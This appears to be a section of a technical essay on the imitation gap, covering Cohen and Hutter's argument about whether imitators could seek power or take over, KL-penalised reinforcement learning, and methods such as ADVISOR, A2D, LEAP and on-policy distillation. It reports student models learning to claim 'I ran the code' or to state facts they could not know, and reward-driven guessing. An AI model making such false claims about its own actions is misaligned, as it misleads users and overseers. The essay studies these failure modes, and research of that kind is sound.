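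In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a reader argued, much as Cohen and Hutter do, that a suitable program could distinguish a dangerous imitator from the person it imitates. Krueger replied that imitation too good to detect might be possible one day, but that the post was about systems people might build in the coming decades. With a computation gap, the imitation is bound to be detectable, and safety depends on the kind of mistakes the learner makes. Policy averaging produces mixtures of things the demonstrator does, which can be bad, as in Poisoned Doors, but don't amount to pursuing a new goal. This supports Cohen and Hutter's conclusion for learners that average, but provides little evidence about situations unlike anything in the training data.

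In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one reader accepted its conclusion but objected to its main argument. The reader argued that people may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, so history doesn't show what a person, or a good imitation of one, would do with that ability. The reader thinks imitators are safe mainly because they won't be that powerful, and considers this a poor guarantee in the long run. Another participant answered that most people don't want that much power and would take few risks to get it. Others pointed out that some people do want mass death, so it also matters whom the model imitates.

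The reply also covers only systems that learn purely by imitation. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term much more dangerous. Developers often combine the two by training an imitator further on rewards, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the original is a Bayesian imitator, one that weighs many possible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour.

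Part of the difficulty is that an uncertain imitator gives some probability to things the demonstrator would never do. If it gives a plan one chance in a million, an agent that always follows that plan has a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. A computation gap makes this worse. An exact imitator of the maze demonstrator gives every wrong route a probability of zero, so the KL penalty for taking one is infinite. The learner that heads only for the exit has to guess the first ten turns, so the penalty for any particular sequence of those turns is 6.9 nats.

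Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this exactly.

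## Training methods that account for the gap

Researchers designed most remedies for the imitation gap to help learners that see less than their demonstrators, often robots that learn from an expert with a complete view of a simulation. Some of these remedies also help learners that compute less than their demonstrators, but others don't.

### Imitating only what the learner can reproduce

ADVISOR, the method that solved Poisoned Doors, combines imitation with reinforcement learning and sets the balance separately for each situation. Weihs and colleagues define its loss as

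w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reward loss), with w = e^(−αd).

The distance d is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's policy and an auxiliary policy trained by imitation alone, usually as a second output layer on the learner's own network. The parameter α sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows.

If the demonstrator always takes the same action, w is the auxiliary policy's probability for that action, raised to the power α. In Poisoned Doors, the auxiliary policy opens each free door a third of the time. With α = 4, w is 1/81, so the learner trains almost entirely on reward. In a corridor with only one way forward, the auxiliary policy moves forward with probability 1, so w is 1 and the learner only imitates.

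In a simulated-home navigation test, agents trained with ADVISOR reached their destination in 88.2% of trials, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning alone, 76.7% for imitation alone and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of the two. When agents had to find a certain kind of object, reinforcement learning alone finished slightly ahead, with 31.6% to ADVISOR's 29.9%, although ADVISOR had led by 22.7% to 11.1% after a tenth of the training.

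The method also works with some bad demonstrators. In one maze task, the demonstrator gave random instructions near the goal. The auxiliary policy couldn't predict these, so the learner mostly ignored them. It scored 0.94 out of 1, while the best of the other methods scored 0.74.

ADVISOR needs a reward, and its weights are not very informative early in training. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that the auxiliary policy must learn to imitate before it can guide the main one.

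The weight depends on whether the auxiliary policy can reproduce an action, whatever the reason, so in principle ADVISOR also detects a computation gap. If the learner can't compute the middle digits of a product, w would be close to 1 for the last digit and (1/10)^α for each of those middle digits. But the learner can't learn those digits from rewards either. Rewards help only if it has a better option, such as using a calculator or answering "I don't know," if that scores higher than a wrong answer.

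ADVISOR can fail even when a calculator is available. In Gao's example, the learner can predict perfectly when the demonstrator will skip the calculator, so ADVISOR gives that choice a weight of 1 and the learner keeps copying it.

### Teachers that allow for their students

Another approach is to change what the demonstrator does. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to get past a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice. The expert knows where the patch is, so it walks across the ice and avoids it. The learner can't see the patch, so it should walk around the lake, but the expert never demonstrates this.

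In the simulation, an agent loses 2 points for each step, gains 20 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for falling through the ice. The expert averages 10.66 points. An imitator crosses the ice and averages −26.6, although it would score 4 by walking around the lake.

The A2D method trains the expert to maximise the reward that its imitator earns. The learner imitates the current expert and acts in the simulation, and A2D uses the results to adjust the expert. If imitators keep falling through the ice, the expert learns to walk around the lake. A2D applies reinforcement learning to the expert, which works from a short description of the scene, while the learner only has to imitate the expert from images. A2D reliably found the best policy in the lake task and in one where the learner had to press a button to reveal a hazard. Direct reinforcement learning from images found neither policy in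 the allotted training.

A2D could in principle help with a computation gap too. A chess teacher trained this way would stop recommending sacrifices that its learner can't follow up. But the method needs both a reward and a teacher that training can modify, which rules out human demonstrators and fixed programs like Stockfish.

A language model can adapt its teaching when prompted to. In Choudhury and Sodhi's *Better Than Your Teacher* (2024), GPT-4o teaches Llama 3 8B. The learner attempts a task in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and GPT-4o then rewrites the learner's reasoning and actions where they went wrong. GPT-4o is given the locations of all objects but instructed not to reveal them. If the learner searched drawers while the phone was on a desk, GPT-4o writes that phones are often on desks, so desks are worth searching first. The learner trains on the corrections and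 tries again.

This method, LEAP, raised the learner's success rate from 65.7% to 91.0% after one round and 91.8% after three. GPT-4o without the hidden information also scored 65.7%. When a copy of the learner with the hidden information replaced GPT-4o as the teacher, the learner reached 91.8% after two rounds.

Choudhury and Sodhi prove that at least one of the policies from these rounds satisfies

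learner's reward ≥ teacher's reward − h(ε + γ),

where rewards are averages per step. Here ε measures how far the teacher's actions are from anything a learner without the hidden information could do, h measures how costly deviations from the teacher are, and γ is a training error that shrinks with more rounds. Suppose h = 1 and γ is negligible. A teacher that earns 0.95 with ε = 0.30 guarantees the learner 0.65. A weaker teacher that earns 0.85 with ε = 0.05 guarantees 0.80.

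Five prompts for GPT-4o, the teacher, tested this trade-off, each allowing it to use more of the hidden information than the last. After one round, the most cautious teacher's student succeeded in 73.1% of games and the middle teacher's in 91%. The least cautious teacher's student succeeded in only 5.2%, down from 65.7% at the start. This teacher had named the right action but stated the object's location as the reason, so its student presumably learned to state locations it could not know.

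LEAP helped less in a test of Bash commands, where the hidden information was the correct command. The gap here is partly computational, since a good enough programmer could work out the command from the request and the files. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 41.4% to 49.9%, still well below GPT-4o's 71.3%, while the 70B version improved from 60.3% to 71.8%.

### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

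Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. A standard remedy is DAgger, in which the learner acts and the demonstrator labels each step with the action it would have taken. DAgger doesn't fix policy averaging, because in the corridor with a goal at an unknown end, the demonstrator still chooses left half the time and right half the time.

Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, found that it helps to let the learner act for a while and then have the expert take over for a whole sequence of steps. The learner trains to predict that sequence from its own history. If the learner has walked to the wrong end of the corridor, the expert turns around and walks to the other end. The learner has already seen that the goal isn't at its end, so it can learn to turn around too.

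The same procedure teaches the learner to search three doors for a prize. After the learner opens a wrong door, the expert always goes straight to the right one, which is equally likely to be either of the other two. After two wrong doors, the expert always goes to the third. By imitating these choices, the learner finds the prize in two attempts on average, compared with three for an imitator that guesses among all three doors each time.

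The researchers tested the method, ASTEROID, in eleven environments. In simulated robot tasks with limited sensing, it needed about a hundredth as many interactions as reinforcement learning. But the learner can discover hidden facts only through the kinds of actions the expert takes. It would never learn to press a button that reveals the hazard, because an expert that already knows where the hazard is doesn't press it. If the learner fails because it hasn't finished a calculation, a wrong attempt is useful only if something reveals the error, such as a program's tests.

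### Noisy teachers and long answers

Foster and colleagues showed that imitating a clean demonstrator doesn't have to get harder as answers get longer, as long as the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that condition but lets the demonstrator make mistakes. At each step, the demonstrator follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise samples its action from a noise distribution. The goal is for the learner to match the clean policy.

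With behaviour cloning, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as

(1 − η)^−(H+2),

where H is the number of steps. When η is 10%, a demonstrator completes 100 steps without a mistake only once in about 38,000 attempts. The recordings therefore contain little evidence of what it would do late in a correct solution. If the learner acts and asks the noisy demonstrator for advice along the way, it can reach those late steps itself. The number of attempts then grows no faster than about H²/(1 − η)². Going from 100 steps to 200 multiplies the bound for cloning by about 38,000 and the bound for on-policy training by four.

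Experiments with small transformers were consistent with this. The task was to find the remainder when the sum of 31 numbers is divided by 7, writing out the steps. When the teacher made no mistakes, behaviour cloning learned fastest. When the teacher had a 20% chance of going wrong at each token and wrote nonsense after its first mistake, cloning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions. The researchers' own versions of on-policy distillation reached perfect accuracy. In these, the learner writes its most likely token at each step, as it does in use, instead of sampling as in the standard forms.

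The theory assumes that the learner can represent the clean policy, so it doesn't cover a computation gap. A test on school word problems is closer to this case, because the teacher has 1 billion parameters and the student has 270 million. On-policy methods beat cloning in that test even when the teacher wasn't artificially noisy. This may be because the student's smaller size causes mistakes that the teacher doesn't make.

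### Scoring every token

With large language models, on-policy distillation is mainly a way to save computation. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from an AI company, describes a common version. The student writes a solution, and each token x receives the reward

log p_teacher(x) − log p_student(x).

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the reward is −3.9. The average of this reward over the student's own tokens is minus the reverse KL. Every token gets its own reward, whereas reinforcement learning with a correct-or-incorrect grade gives one reward for a whole solution.

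The company quotes these results from the developers of the Qwen3 models:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded solutions | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, Thinking Machines first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 recorded solutions, which brought it to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more recordings would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, but it extrapolated that amount and didn't run the training.

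The exact scores may be unreliable. Robert and Qader note that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory, and that a random training signal can raise a Qwen model's scores. These problems cast less doubt on the difference in compute, and developers have acted on it. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers that scored its attempts.

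### Scores do not supply the missing steps

Suppose a learner that must multiply in a single pass can't work out the middle digit of 347 × 268. It writes 92,396 instead of 92,996, and the teacher gives the 3 a very low score. On the next question, the right digit might be 3 and the learner might write 8. Each score is accurate, but the learner can't tell these questions apart, so it can't use the scores to learn which digit to write for which question. Whether it minimizes forward or reverse KL, its best policy is still to give every digit a probability of 10%.

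If the learner writes out its working, the teacher can penalise the first wrong carry. In a similar example from Thinking Machines, the student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the preceding words. The method therefore corrects the steps that lead to an answer, and has little to correct when the learner writes none.

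Another of the company's experiments suggests that a student may need little new ability to match its teacher. The researchers improved a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach the original version. The student roughly matched its teacher's AIME score after training on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem. One problem can't have taught it much mathematics, so it had probably learned to make better use of methods it already had. Teacher and student also had the same architecture, so the student could do any computation its teacher could.

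*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the method works only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher offers capabilities that the student hasn't already seen in training. Reverse KL also works poorly on tokens that the student almost never writes, so Thinking Machines first trains the student on recorded solutions.

### What reverse KL does to calibration

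On-policy training can also make a learner overconfident. For a learner that can't distinguish some of the cases S that its teacher can, the lowest average reverse KL comes from

q(a) ∝ exp(E[log p(a|S)]),

a geometric average of the teacher's probabilities. Forward KL selects the ordinary average.

Suppose the assistant who books taxis knows which airport her employer means and gives it a probability of 99%, and that 70% of the flights leave from Heathrow. Forward KL trains the learner to give Heathrow about 70%, which is calibrated. Reverse KL trains it to give Heathrow odds of 99^0.4, or 6.3 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. If the assistant is 99.9% sure, the learner's probability rises to 94%, although the learner has no more information than before. The results would be the same if the learner could see the flight details but could not finish the calculation needed to identify the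 airport.

This problem didn't appear with the three missing digits because all ten values of each digit were equally likely. Thinking Machines reports accuracy but not calibration, so its experiments don't show how large the effect is in practice. Forward KL avoids this distortion, but a learner trained with it still outputs guesses without marking them as guesses.

### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

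A learner that knows a demonstrator's goal can pursue it by different means. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a learner to do this without access to rewards. In the paper's main example, one of two doors hides gold, which earns 10 points, and the other hides a tiger, which loses 100. The learner can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger. The expert knows where the gold is and never listens, so a learner that imitates the expert picks a door at random and averages −45 points. A learner with perfect hearing would earn 9 by listening first.

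Their method, BIG, first infers the rewards that best explain the expert's choices, assuming the expert usually takes the action with the highest long-term value. These choices show that gold is better than a tiger, but not how large the penalty for listening is. A person then supplies an estimate of that penalty and a list of situations where exploring is acceptable. Finally, the learner practises in a simulator and finds the policy with the highest expected reward, given what it knows at each point.

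Suppose the learner's hearing is right 85% of the time. After one sound, opening the quieter door would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. A second sound from the same side makes the learner 97% sure and raises the average to 6.7 points. So the learner should listen at least twice before opening a door, which no expert demonstrated.

The learner's behaviour depends heavily on the estimated penalty for listening. In the experiments, learners listened less when the estimated penalty was high, and listened forever when the estimate made listening as rewarding as gold. In a larger maze with a similar choice of doors, a range of moderate estimates led to good behaviour, while a learner without any estimate picked a door at random.

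The method also has to infer what the expert knew in each recording, because otherwise it can mistake a forced detour for a preference. The experiments avoided this problem by giving the program the correct formula for this inference. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge that a larger system would have to learn it.

They consider only hidden facts, but using a calculator can play the same role as listening. From Gao's demonstrator, a learner might infer that right answers earn a large reward and that each use of the calculator carries a small penalty. If it also knows how bad it is at mental arithmetic, it will use the calculator for small products too. The learner therefore needs an accurate estimate of its own ability, which it can't get from the recordings because they show only the demonstrator's.

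### Tools, written steps and declining to answer

The most direct remedy for a computation gap is to give the learner more computation, by letting it write out its working or use a tool.

Poddar and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 on controlling a simulated robot arm that picks up a peg and puts it in a hole. When the model chose each movement directly, it almost never succeeded, because it couldn't place the peg precisely enough. When it wrote short programs to control the arm, it succeeded about 65% of the time. The programs supplied precise control, but the model also had complete information about the scene. With only a camera on the robot's wrist, it succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 78% for a policy trained with ASTEROID. The researchers conclude that the model's weakness in this setting was in exploring the table.

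A learner with a tool must also learn when to use it, and the imitator in Gao's example uses its calculator too rarely. Developers can correct this with rewards, or by adding calculator use to the demonstrations wherever the learner needs it.

When no tool is available, the learner can still decline to answer. Kang and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. A developer could do the same for calculations by having the learner attempt each training question several times, then changing the target to "I don't know" for questions it usually gets wrong.

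Scores can have the same effect. Suppose a right answer earns r points, a wrong one loses c, and declining earns nothing. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above

c/(r + c).

With the scores that Kang and colleagues used, 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, the threshold is 60%.

Either method works only if the learner can tell which questions it will get wrong. Suppose it gets 40% of products right without a calculator, and scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. It averages −0.2 if it always answers, and 0.4 if it declines only the products it would get wrong. If all the products look equally hard to it, it can do no better than decline every time and score 0. The number of digits is an obvious clue to how hard a multiplication is, but a network playing chess might have no comparable clue, because a position that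 looks quiet may contain a long combination.

### Errors that come from the reward

ADVISOR, A2D and most training in tool use depend on a reward, and models can learn the wrong lesson from a reward, as the CoinRun agents did. Rewards can also encourage guessing and make a model's probabilities less reliable.

Reward training may also fail to teach the missing skill because, according to Robert and Qader, reinforcement learning tends to shift probability towards reasoning the model already produces. The chess network trained on its own games had the same limitation.

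Thinking Machines calls the teacher's scores "unhackable" because a low reverse KL always means the teacher would probably have written something similar. But the student still learns any faults in the teacher's text. A teacher that normally runs code will give a high probability to "I ran the code", even when the student that wrote it cannot run code. A developer who wants to remove such claims needs a separate check, such as comparing them with a log of the programs that ran.
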